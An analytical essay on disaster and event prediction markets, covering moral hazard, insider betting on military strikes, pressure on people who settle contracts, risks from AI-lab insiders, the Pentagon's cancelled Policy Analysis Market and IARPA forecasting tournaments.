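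Few people would commit murder for $49,000, though some have done it for less. It would take less money to tempt someone into negligence. Someone who holds *N* contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens, and who raises its probability by *d*, gains *N* × *d* dollars in expectation. If a safety inspector with 50,000 contracts ignores a fault, and the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 12%, the inspector's contracts are worth $5,000 more. It would also be much harder to prove that the inspector ignored the fault for money than to prove the same motive for a murder.

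An assassination market is designed to make the incentive to cause harm as strong as possible. In the 1990s the American writer Jim Bell proposed that people contribute anonymously to a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date of a named person's death. The killer would be in the best position to predict it, so the prize would act as a bounty. Sellers in an ordinary market want to make money, so they stop selling when the price looks suspicious. Bell's contributors would expect to lose their money and accept the loss because they wanted the person dead.

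In July 2018, within weeks of Augur's launch, anonymous users listed contracts on it about whether various public figures would be killed or die by the end of the year. Augur is a prediction market that runs as software on a public blockchain, and its developers said they did not control what people listed. Very little money was staked, and nobody is known to have acted on the contracts. The episode showed that people would create such contracts when nobody could stop them, but it is weak evidence about whether a large prize would lead someone to act on one.

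### Rewarding people who leak secrets

An officer who knows a strike will happen on Saturday can buy Yes at 10 cents and expect to make about 90 cents on each contract. These purchases push up the price. On Polymarket anyone can also see the trades, listed under pseudonyms, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes automated traders built to spot likely insiders and copy their trades. An enemy's intelligence service could watch for the same signs.

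A secret is worth more when the contract is more precise. The Collective looked at 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Contracts covering more than a week had an average Yes price of 43 cents, so a winning $1,000 bet at that price made a profit of $1,325. Single-day contracts averaged 10 cents, so the same bet made $9,000.

The case that has gone furthest in court concerns the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, opened a Polymarket account around 26 December, placed about 13 bets totaling about $33,000 that Maduro would fall or US forces would enter Venezuela, and made $409,881. Three days after the raid, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming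 he had lost access to his email.

Police arrested Van Dyke in April. He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction, and the CFTC filed its first insider-trading case over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026, and his lawyers intend to argue that people did not widely regard prediction-market trading by military personnel as illegal or improper, ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reported. His lawyers had earlier sought to have the case dismissed, arguing that the contracts are not "swaps", the type of derivative the charges depend on, but the court refused and left that question for the trial, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke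 Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026).

Israeli prosecutors have charged an air force reserve major and a civilian friend over bets on the strike on Iran in June 2025. According to Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*, the indictment alleges that the major learned the date at a classified briefing and sent it to his friend on WhatsApp. The friend won $162,663 and split the money with him. (JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* puts the total at $152,331.) The friend also told five acquaintances the secret before the attack. This seems more alarming than the winnings, because any of them could have told others.

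More cases may follow. In August 2026 Israeli authorities arrested another air force officer over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*). He was expected to be charged with breach of trust, pending a hearing (The Yeshiva World, *BETTING SCANDAL*). That month, US prosecutors were preparing charges against a serviceman suspected of making over $1 million from bets on action against Iran and Venezuela (NEWSru.co.il, *WSJ*, 2026, summarising the Wall Street Journal's report). Polymarket itself had referred dozens of traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

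The best-known bets on Iran, by contrast, drew suspicion because of their timing. Before the US and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026, six new accounts bet that the US would strike by that day. They made about $1.2 million according to Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, or about $989,000 according to IBTimes UK's *Suspected Insiders Reportedly Made Nearly £780K Betting on a US Strike*. Quartz reported that one account, "Magamyman", staked $87,000 about 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and ended with more than $553,000. In two similar episodes mentioned by Oyer, over a dozen accounts won more than $600,000 on a surprise attack on Iran in June 2025, and seven made $1.4 million on a ceasefire in April 2026. An account called "Skoobidoobnj" turned nearly $9,000 into over $100,000 by betting on a US airstrike at odds of about ten to one, according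 to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*.

These bets look bad, but journalists notice the accounts that won. When people trade hundreds of millions of dollars on the date of a war that many expect, some will pick the right day by luck. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reports that suspected insiders won 98% of their bets on Iran. If accounts were suspected partly because they won, that selection explains some of the high win rate.

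Law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir tried to look at the whole market. They scored pairs of traders and contracts on profit, timing, how one-sided the trading was, and the size of the bet relative to other people's bets and the trader's own. The 210,718 pairs they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million, far more than chance would predict in their test. They acknowledge that a flagged trade might have been a hedge or a coincidence, and Mitts has said that the scope of the problem is "open for debate" (Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*). Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, reports that another group using a different test found only 1,950 candidate insiders among 1.72 million accounts.

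The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's evidence is narrower and more persuasive. The group examined bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, which should win no more than 35% of the time if prices are about right. Such bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket, but 52% of the time on military and defence contracts. Bets on the same strike all win together, so a handful of surprise attacks could account for much of the difference. Even so, more than half of the longshot bets placed in the last twelve hours before these contracts closed were winners, a pattern that insider trading would produce.

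It is less clear how much the leaks endangered anyone. Iran's commanders would not have learned much from a price of 17% an hour before the strikes, and the charges against Van Dyke do not include a claim that anyone in Venezuela noticed his bets. A government could also place bets to mislead an enemy who relied on such signals, as ForkLog's commentator suggested. But a trader who moves the price only slightly adds little to the forecast. If insiders traded enough to make the price a good warning for the public, they would also warn the target.

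### Pressing the people who decide or report the outcome

Every contract needs somebody to establish what happened. If large sums depend on a reporter's wording or an official's signature, traders who are about to lose can try to change it, even if they have no secret information and no power over the event.

In the clearest example, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported in March 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day did not count intercepted missiles, so people who had bet No could lose money because of his report. Fabian wrote that strangers pressed him to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed, and that some threatened his life. He did not change the story.

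In November 2025, Polymarket was using the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad. Shortly before the contract settled, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there, and the edit later disappeared. 404 Media reported that the institute acknowledged an unauthorised edit and apologised, but did not say that betting was the motive. Here too, the suspicion of a betting motive rests on timing, but the incident shows that a research group can end up settling bets without having agreed to.

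Traders can also try to sway the vote among holders of the UMA token that settles disputes on Polymarket. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as Yes, although the two countries had signed nothing. Critics blamed one large holder, who had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the result unexpected but gave no refunds.

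Vague wording makes all this easier. Nechepurenko examined 32 markets from documented insider cases and found that 14 depended on ambiguous terms such as "strike" or "custody". Someone had to decide what those terms meant after people had placed their bets. Registered exchanges have such disputes too, as Kalshi did after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

For public officials, the evidence so far is more about the temptation to profit from their positions than about threats from bettors. In March 2026 the White House warned its staff not to bet using non-public information, although officials said they had no evidence of anyone doing so. In November Kalshi paused trading on contracts about what President Trump would say in public, which had raised concerns about insiders (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). A speechwriter could settle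 such a contract by adding a word to a speech. An official in charge of a military operation or an emergency declaration could just as easily delay it past a contract's deadline, which would do far more harm.

### Do stock markets already offer the same gain?

Defenders of disaster markets reply that people can already profit from disasters on ordinary exchanges. Someone who expects an attack on an airliner can sell the airline's shares short or buy put options on them, which gain value when the share price falls. Those markets are far bigger than any contract on Polymarket, so banning event contracts would remove only a small part of the temptation.

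At least one person has tried to profit by causing a disaster. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay if the club's shares fell. The attack injured two people. In 2018 a court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The case supports the reply, since he didn't need a prediction market, but it also makes it hard to dismiss moral hazard as imaginary.

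Other suspicions have not held up as well. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, unusually many people bought put options on the parent companies of United and American Airlines. Investigators traced the trades, and *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) gave innocent explanations. A single US institution with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September, as part of a strategy that also involved buying American Airlines shares. Much of the suspicious trading in American came the day after a newsletter recommended it to subscribers. The economist Allen Poteshman later compared the trading with its normal level and found it unusual enough to be consistent with advance knowledge. Both findings can be right, because unusual trading can have a harmless cause. This should lower confidence in the inferences about Iran, because outsiders can't see who made those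 trades.

Mitts was involved in a similar dispute over the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In *Trading on Terror?* (2023), Robert Jackson and Mitts reported a spike in short selling of an Israeli share fund five days before the attack, and argued that some traders had known about the attack in advance. They also pointed to short selling of shares in Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange rejected their conclusion and showed that Jackson and Mitts had read prices in agorot as prices in shekels, which overstated the possible profit on Leumi a hundredfold, as 3.2 billion shekels instead of 32 million. The correction did not affect the finding of a spike in the share fund, but nobody has publicly shown that the sellers knew of the attack.

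So the reply holds for only some disasters. An airline's shares would fall after an attack, but no share price depends closely on whether a particular leader loses power by 31 January, while an event contract pays in full on exactly that question. Investigators can also usually find out who owns a brokerage account, which made the Commission's explanations possible. A trader on Polymarket's international site may be much harder to identify.

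### Insiders at AI laboratories

People at AI laboratories are the first to learn of many failures that outsiders would like to forecast. A security team may learn of a theft of model weights weeks before the company tells anyone, and engineers see the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective rates insider risk highest for decisions by institutions, because so many people advise on them and carry them out. A laboratory's response to a theft would involve executives, lawyers and outside investigators as well as the security team.

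People already seem to be trading on AI laboratories' secrets, though about product launches rather than disasters. Mitts and Ofir describe a trader who appeared to know in advance about OpenAI's web browser. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that another account made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. In both cases, the inside knowledge is inferred from the trading. Wired provided firmer evidence in February 2026, when it reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

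When people bet on failures, the worst incentive may be to keep quiet about them. Manifold's play-money question on stolen AI model weights, which stood at 41%, pays out on Yes only if a company discloses the theft before 2027. Suppose it used dollars and a manager at the company held 50,000 No contracts, bought at 59 cents each for $29,500. If thieves took the weights in December 2026 and the company disclosed it at once, the manager would lose the whole stake. If the company waited until January, the manager would make $20,500. The manager would be $50,000 better off with a delay of a few days, and might have a say in the timing. Meanwhile, other laboratories would not know to check their own systems.

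Staff could also cause a failure or let one happen. Postponing a security fix might raise the chance of a theft by several percentage points and would look like overwork. But $5,000 or even $50,000 is small compared with the pay of senior researchers at the leading laboratories, so a small market would probably tempt contractors and junior staff more. Staff at a listed company could already bet against its shares. Insider-trading law is much better established for shares, and Mitts and Ofir note that securities law probably does not cover most event contracts.

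Moral hazard matters least for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Hardly anyone would cause one for money, and whoever owed the winnings might be dead. It matters more for a $100 million accident, which one person might be able to cause, survive and profit from.

Pressure over how bets are settled could be worse for AI than for war. A missile leaves a visible crater, but establishing the cause of an AI accident may depend on one company's internal logs and a few investigators' judgement. Traders could press those investigators, or the people who maintain an incident database, to blame the software or the user. A trader betting on the number of incidents might be able to push the count over a threshold without threatening anyone, by placing a few extra news stories.

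Since March 2026, Polymarket's rules have barred anyone who has confidential information about an outcome, or could influence it, from trading on it, and the ban can cover company officials (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kalshi and Polymarket place new bans on insider trading*). The drawback of similar rules for laboratory staff is that if a company hid a theft, an employee's bet might be the first public sign of it. If a market successfully excluded such employees, its forecasts of the theft would not reflect what they knew.

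## The case for disaster markets, and the Pentagon project that tested it

Supporters of disaster markets welcome some of the trades that worry the critics, because a bet by someone with inside knowledge can reveal that knowledge to everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for such markets for decades, and he helped design the Policy Analysis Market, the Pentagon project that collapsed in July 2003. The market never opened, so nobody knows how well it would have forecast events, but the episode showed how quickly a government could abandon the idea.

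### Paying people for what they know

In *Idea Futures*, Hanson argues that politicians and the media rely too much on pundits, who do well by telling good stories and supporting one another. A betting market would instead reward people who turn out to be right, and pundits who kept losing money would learn to stay away.

Government agencies have a further problem. Their staff may be clever and well informed, but "they also know there are certain things their bosses want to hear", as Hanson put it in Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?*. Suppose an agency officially gives an allied government a 5% chance of falling this year, and an analyst thinks the chance is 30%. Saying so in a meeting could harm the analyst's career, but if the market price is also 5 cents, the analyst can buy Yes anonymously and expect a profit. Hanson adds that people who know nothing have a reason to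 keep quiet, because they would expect to lose money.

A market can also combine facts that are spread among many people. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who argued that plenty of relevant information existed before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but that the government had no way to bring it together.

Prices can change as soon as somebody trades on news, whereas a committee has to meet first. Looney, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of oil futures, which fell in the first days of the Iraq War in March 2003, then rose again when it became clear that the regime would not collapse within days. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, investors quickly singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part that an official panel took months to identify. But traders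 can also react quickly and be wrong. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the new owner of Thiokol's business fell by almost 12%, while those of Lockheed Martin, whose fuel-tank foam became the main suspect, fell by about 3%.

None of this requires bets on particular attacks. In *Policy Markets*, Hanson is mainly interested in prices that bear directly on a decision, such as the chance of war if one candidate wins an election compared with the chance if the other does. But he later defended markets on terrorist attacks themselves. In *Terrorism Futures*, the blogger Peter (2005) described this as a defence of the straw man that politicians had attacked in 2003. He thought such markets might have some value in predicting features of an attack, but much less than a market on how changes to the homeland security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

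### Insurance, and information for people under attack

Some supporters value disaster contracts as insurance, as Hockett does for hurricanes. A reader of Econlib, an economics site, proposed one that would pay $10 if an act of terrorism on US soil caused over $100 million in damage, so that a company with $100 million in assets could insure itself by buying 10 million contracts. Insurers could buy them too and charge lower premiums. Another reader replied that if nobody will write $100 million of terrorism insurance, probably nobody will sell 10 million contracts either. The first reader answered that many small investors might each take $1,000 of the risk when no single insurer would take all of it.

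That answer is somewhat persuasive, but no one has tested it on anything like that scale. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that only a wealthy and sophisticated elite would use terrorism futures to protect themselves. Looney replied that the Pentagon's limits on bets made this very unlikely, and that the rich already buy insurance. The same limits would have prevented any business from insuring itself on the Policy Analysis Market, so the insurance argument supports a much larger market than the Pentagon planned.

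Polymarket defended its war contracts in 2026 by saying that they help people in danger. In a note above its contracts on Iran, it called accurate forecasts "particularly invaluable in gut-wrenching times like today", according to The Daily Beast's *Polymarket defends profiting off war as suspicious accounts win big*. The company said it had spoken to people directly affected by the attacks, who had dozens of questions, and had realised that prediction markets could answer them in ways that television news and X could not. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reported that bettors placed $425.4 million on geopolitical questions in the week ending 1 March, up from $163.9 million a week earlier.

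The argument has some merit, because anyone can read a price without betting. Someone in Tehran who has never heard of an event contract could benefit from a good estimate of whether American troops will invade. But the only evidence in the note is the company's own account of conversations with unnamed people. A family deciding whether to sleep in a shelter needs to know whether missiles are likely to hit their city that night, which they could not learn from contracts on regime change or the ousting of Ali Khamenei. The daily contract on Iranian strikes against Israel is more relevant, but it covers the whole country, and it also led bettors to threaten the journalist Emanuel Fabian.

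### What DARPA paid for

In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran a programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky research, to fund work on prediction markets from 2001. DARPA's programme was later named FutureMAP. According to Hanson's summary of the call for proposals in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, DARPA said that such markets worked elsewhere and asked researchers to show that they worked for the Pentagon's problems.

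By December 2001 two small firms had won grants. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa, which had been running election markets since the 1980s. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech economist John Ledyard, worked with Hanson and his colleague David Porter at George Mason University. Net Exchange's project became the Policy Analysis Market.

DARPA planned to pay each firm $100,000 for the first six months and then pay one of them $750,000 for two more years, but more money became available, so it kept both. Net Exchange also won interim funding of up to $100,000. It had spent about two-thirds of its second-phase money when the project ended, so at the planned rates the market cost taxpayers about $700,000. Foster had asked for another $8 million for FutureMAP over the next few years but never received it.

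The designers first hoped to forecast instability around the world. They narrowed the project to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that would decide how the contracts settled, charged a lot per country.

Accounts of the launch differ, partly because the plans kept changing. Net Exchange's team described the market at a conference in June 2003, in a short paper by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, in *The Policy Analysis Market*. Their dates and numbers compare with the others as follows:

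| Account | Planned opening | Traders | Limit on a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polk and colleagues | September 2003 | System designed for 10,000 | None mentioned |
| Looney | 1 October 2003 | 1,000 at first, at least 10,000 by January 2004 | $100 |
| Hanson | 1 September 2003 for testers, January 2004 for the public | 100 testers at first | A few tens of dollars |

Hanson explains that the team settled on 100 testers, each with $100 of the project's money, because its funding had become uncertain. The Senate had already voted to cut off funding for the office that ran FutureMAP, for reasons unrelated to betting.

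### What people would have traded

The market would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each quarter, traders would have forecast each country's economic health, civil stability, military activity, and economic and military involvement with the United States. Five broader contracts would have covered US share prices, US economic output, world trade, American military deaths and deaths from terrorism.

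The June 2003 paper also describes contracts on special events with a clear yes-or-no outcome. Traders would suggest these contracts, and the operators would approve or reject them. One of Looney's examples is whether the US would recognize Palestine by a particular date.

Hanson most wanted people to bet on combinations. One of his examples was how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then in neighbouring countries, and then the price of oil. The project's website illustrated the idea with invented prices for two events, the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy and the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. Looney reproduces them:

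| | Iraqi regime survives | Iraqi regime does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Overall, the monarchy has a 35% chance of falling. That chance rises to 60% (0.30 ÷ 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives the month and drops to 10% (0.05 ÷ 0.50) if it does not.

An expert on Jordan may think the monarchy's chance of falling if the Iraqi regime survives is higher than 60%, but have no opinion about the war in Iraq. That expert could buy a conditional contract for 60 cents. It would pay $1 if the regime survived and the monarchy fell, and nothing if both survived. If the regime did not survive, the expert would get the 60 cents back. Polk and colleagues thought that most of the knowledge worth buying was conditional, since a specialist on one country often knows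 what would follow from an event without knowing whether it will happen.

Officials would have had to be careful not to mistake correlation for causation in these prices. Suppose the prices implied that unrest in Saudi Arabia was more likely if US troops left. That could be because the withdrawal would cause unrest, or because the Pentagon would be more likely to withdraw troops if it saw unrest coming. The conditional price would be the same in both cases, but keeping the troops there would help prevent unrest only in the first.

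### A market that trades with everyone

A hundred yes-or-no events have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of outcomes, and no exchange could find a buyer and a seller for each. Polk and colleagues expected few trades on most contracts even with 10,000 traders. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen real-money trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

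His solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. A trader who disagrees with a probability enters a better one, and the program works out the bet that goes with the change. In the logarithmic version for which Hanson is best known, someone who moves a probability from *p* to *q* receives:

- *b* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*) dollars if the event happens,
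- *b* × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)) dollars if it does not.

The second amount is negative when the trader has raised the probability, and *b* sets the size of the stakes. With *b* at $20, a trader who raises a probability from 10% to 20% wins $13.86 if the event happens and loses $2.36 otherwise. The trade makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance is above about 15%. Someone who thinks it is 20% expects to earn the most by stopping at 20%, so the rule gives traders a reason to report their true estimates.

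In laboratory tests, groups of six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. A market maker of this kind gave the most accurate results, and Net Exchange chose it for the launch.

The market maker loses money on average to people who know something, which is how the sponsor pays for their information. DARPA's team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited bets to a few tens of dollars. Divided among 10,000 traders, that comes to $5 each, and it is hard to believe that anyone would have started a war to win a bet there. But such small winnings also weaken Hanson's argument, because $5 is a poor reward for an expert's knowledge of the Saudi royal family. The market would have depended on people who enjoy being right, as Manifold and Metaculus do today.

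### Would officials have learned anything?

Looney is sympathetic to the project but thinks that DARPA "clearly oversold the plan". The agency based its confidence on the theory that prices in busy financial markets rapidly absorb all available information. By 2003 many economists doubted this even for the American stock market, and the Policy Analysis Market would have been far smaller. Looney is also unimpressed by the classroom experiments in which a crowd's average guess beats nearly every individual's. The students guess privately, whereas traders can see the current price and may follow it.

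Looney writes that such a market would work best on broad questions on which many people have scraps of knowledge, such as the growth of Saudi Arabia's economy outside oil, but would be much less useful for the immediate threats that concern national security most. A few attacks close together might push up the price of contracts on further attacks, even if the attacks were unconnected. Nobody can write a contract on an event that nobody has imagined, a point he notes critics made about hijacked planes flying into the World Trade Center.

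A more basic problem is that a market on a preventable attack can have no stable price, because officials may act on the price. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of happening if officials do nothing and a 4% chance if they respond, and they respond whenever the price reaches 20 cents. Traders buy below 20 cents because they expect no response, and sell at 20 cents or more because they expect one, so no price is stable. A trader who correctly sees the danger also loses money if the warning leads officials to prevent the attack. Looney dismisses this objection as irrelevant to the contracts on the project's website, but it matters for any market that is supposed to prevent disasters. A conditional contract that returned everyone's money if officials responded would help, but traders would need to know about a response that the government might prefer to keep secret.

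Looney recommended combining public prices on background conditions with a closed market for government analysts and a few selected outsiders.

### The press conference and the cancellation

The team began publicising its website in June 2003. Charles Polk, Net Exchange's president, had put a sample trading screen faintly in the background of one page. To make the screen colourful, he included two events that the team had no plans to list: the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea.

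On the afternoon of Monday 28 July, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference to denounce the project. They accused the Pentagon of planning "terrorism betting parlors", and Dorgan called the market a "fantasy league terror game", according to Mark (2003) in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*. The team had promised that only a bank would know who the traders were, because it thought many of the best-informed people would insist on anonymity. The senators pointed out that terrorists could use it to profit from their own attacks or to mislead the authorities with false bets. In *Roll the bones*, the blogger Ted (2003) responded "Why not indeed?" to Wyden's question about why terrorists wouldn't simply go online and start betting.

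The small stakes were a good answer to the worry that terrorists would make money. They are a weaker answer to the worry that terrorists would bet to mislead the CIA, because a terrorist with that aim would willingly lose $50. Hanson's team had begun laboratory experiments on manipulation at the very start of the project, and Hanson thinks other traders can profit by correcting a false price, though this requires that somebody else knows the price is false.

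ABC's evening news covered the story that Monday. On Tuesday morning, less than a day after the press conference, John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the programme. Dow Jones was reporting this by 11:26 a.m. in Washington, according to Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*.

In its press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA gave technical reasons. It asked whether adversaries could manipulate the market, and whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to stop attacks. These are serious questions, but DARPA had presumably known about them for two years. Hanson says nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could remove the offensive parts.

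John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office ran the programme, soon lost his job. News organisations reported on 31 July that he would resign, and he had not yet left on 13 August. Within about two months, all research in his office had ended.

### Were the senators wrong about the project?

Hanson calls the senators' accusation false, because the team never planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Polk told the economist Tim Harford that trying to predict a particular attack this way "would be absurd" (Harford 2003, *All bets are off at the Pentagon*).

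This seems right for the contracts that Net Exchange had designed. But the team's list included total deaths from terrorism, so people would have won money when more victims died. The team also invited traders to suggest special events, and the June paper does not rule out attacks, although the operators could have rejected such suggestions.

Wyden and Dorgan were closer to the truth about FutureMAP as a whole, and seem to have wrongly attributed its aims to the website. DARPA had told Congress in May that the programme might help to predict a biological attack on Israel. Its press release on the day of the cancellation still said the goal was to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". Forrest Nelson, one of the Iowa economists, told Nextgov a year later that his group had wanted a market on terrorist attacks, with traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence.

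### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson suspected that people who learned more about the market liked it better, and he tested this on the newspapers. For Hanson (2005), in *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, independent raters scored 396 articles on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. He compared their scores with six signs that a writer was well informed:

- The article mentioned somebody with first-hand knowledge of the project.
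- It appeared longer after the controversy began.
- It was longer.
- It was news and not opinion.
- The publication was prestigious.
- The publication came out less often, as a monthly magazine does.

All six were associated with more favourable coverage, and the differences were statistically significant. Hanson also combined the six in a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the result when the others stay the same. The regression predicted that a 2,000-word news article would give a solidly favourable impression if it mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly 100 days after the controversy began.

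The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, thought the natural interpretation was that journalists approved of the market more as they learned more about it. Hanson concluded that policy had followed uninformed opinion. His study makes it hard to argue that the project looked worse to journalists the more closely they examined it.

But each of the six signs can have another explanation. Most of the insiders journalists could quote had built the market and believed in it. Critics had little reason to write about a cancelled project 100 days later, while someone with a contrarian defence of it still had something new to say. Editors of business and technology monthlies may like markets more than editors of local newspapers do. One reader on Econlib suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea.

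The study also did not measure what the writers valued. Two journalists could know every detail of the contracts and still disagree about whether the government should pay people when a death toll rises. If knowledgeable writers care more about useful forecasts and other writers care more about decency, their articles would differ in the way Hanson found, even if neither group had made a factual mistake. Researchers could better separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen people an accurate description of the contracts and stakes, then seeing how many changed their minds.

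### Why the project collapsed

Many people objected to the bets themselves. Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, recall that newspapers called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". But most of the editorials in Hanson's list are dated 30 July or later, after the Pentagon had given in. The outcry that forced the decision came mainly from Congress and from news reports over one evening and the next morning.

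Private companies' markets survived the scandal, including some that Hahn and Tetlock mention on the capture of Osama bin Laden. This suggests that the government's involvement made the bets harder to accept, though the comparison is imperfect because those companies were not spending public money and a terrorist's capture is easier to welcome than a death. The anger at Polymarket in 2026 shows that people will also condemn a private company, but two senators could not get one to close its market overnight.

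Poindexter was an especially bad sponsor for the market. He had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, and in 1990 a jury convicted him over the Iran-Contra affair, including for lying to Congress, though an appeals court later overturned the convictions. His office was also responsible for Total Information Awareness, a plan to search through large amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. Wyden had led the opposition to that plan, and the Senate had voted to cut off the office's funding because of it. The market was therefore already in trouble, though it might have survived without a scandal because the House had not agreed to the cut. Headlines after the cancellation included "Poindexter's Follies", "Sack Poindexter" and "Another weird idea from Adm. Poindexter".

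The sample screen probably explains when the senators objected. The trade paper Securities Industry News had published "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts" on 17 March 2003, according to *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, and the project continued undisturbed for four months. With the screen, the senators could point to a named victim and a Pentagon-funded web page. Without it, they would still have had DARPA's own example of a biological attack on Israel.

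It is harder to judge how much a prepared defence would have helped. DARPA stayed silent on the crucial day, and Republican senators complained that they had known little about the plan. Hanson told Nextgov that "you don't get any chance to defend yourself" over a government project, but the team could have briefed friendly senators and newspapers before publicising the website. Economists defended the idea in the Washington Post and the New York Times on 31 July, two days too late. Nelson thought keeping the market inside the security agencies would have avoided the problem, but a leak about a secret CIA market on terrorist attacks might have caused a bigger scandal.

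A stronger defence would also have had to show that the market was worth saving. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, noted that the website had five static pages and doubted that anyone had worked out the basic arrangements for an exchange. Replying to similar doubts on Econlib, Hanson said the team had tested prototype software and was a month from starting with its first 100 users. Even if he is right, the Pentagon had very little to gain from defending an unproven experiment, costing less than $1 million, on behalf of an unpopular official whose budget the Senate had already rejected.

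The bets made the project easy to attack, but its sponsor gave senators a reason to attack it, and the Pentagon had almost no reason to defend it. Net Exchange later planned to restart the market privately, without contracts on violence. This would have removed Poindexter, the public money and the most offensive examples at once, so even a launch that drew no objections could not have shown which of them had mattered most.

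## Forecasting AI disasters without open betting

The Pentagon gave up its Middle East market in 2003, but the US government remained interested in using crowds to forecast wars and coups. From 2011 its intelligence agencies paid for tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast such events and earned scores, without betting against anyone. These tournaments seem to have caused no public outcry.

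People who hold the fourth view of disaster markets would apply it to AI too. They think the probability is the useful part of a market, and that officials can get it from scored forecasters, expert panels, incident records and insurers without letting strangers trade on deaths. Gambling laws do not restrict forecasting tournaments, as Yang and Sandberg (2023) note in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*.

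### The intelligence tournaments

The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme held four tournaments between 2011 and 2015 and supported five university teams. Each team recruited its own forecasters, chose how to combine their answers, and sent its probabilities every day to an independent evaluator, who later graded them with the Brier score.

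The senators of 2003 would have recognised the subjects. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) mentions clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. FCW's *IARPA unveils work on predictive intelligence* (2014) reported that a programme manager openly described a question on whether Islamic State would attack Saudi Arabia or any of four nearby countries. The forecast jumped around the time of the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, apparently because news reports had mentioned a threat to it. On that question, the crowd may have added little to what newspaper readers already knew.

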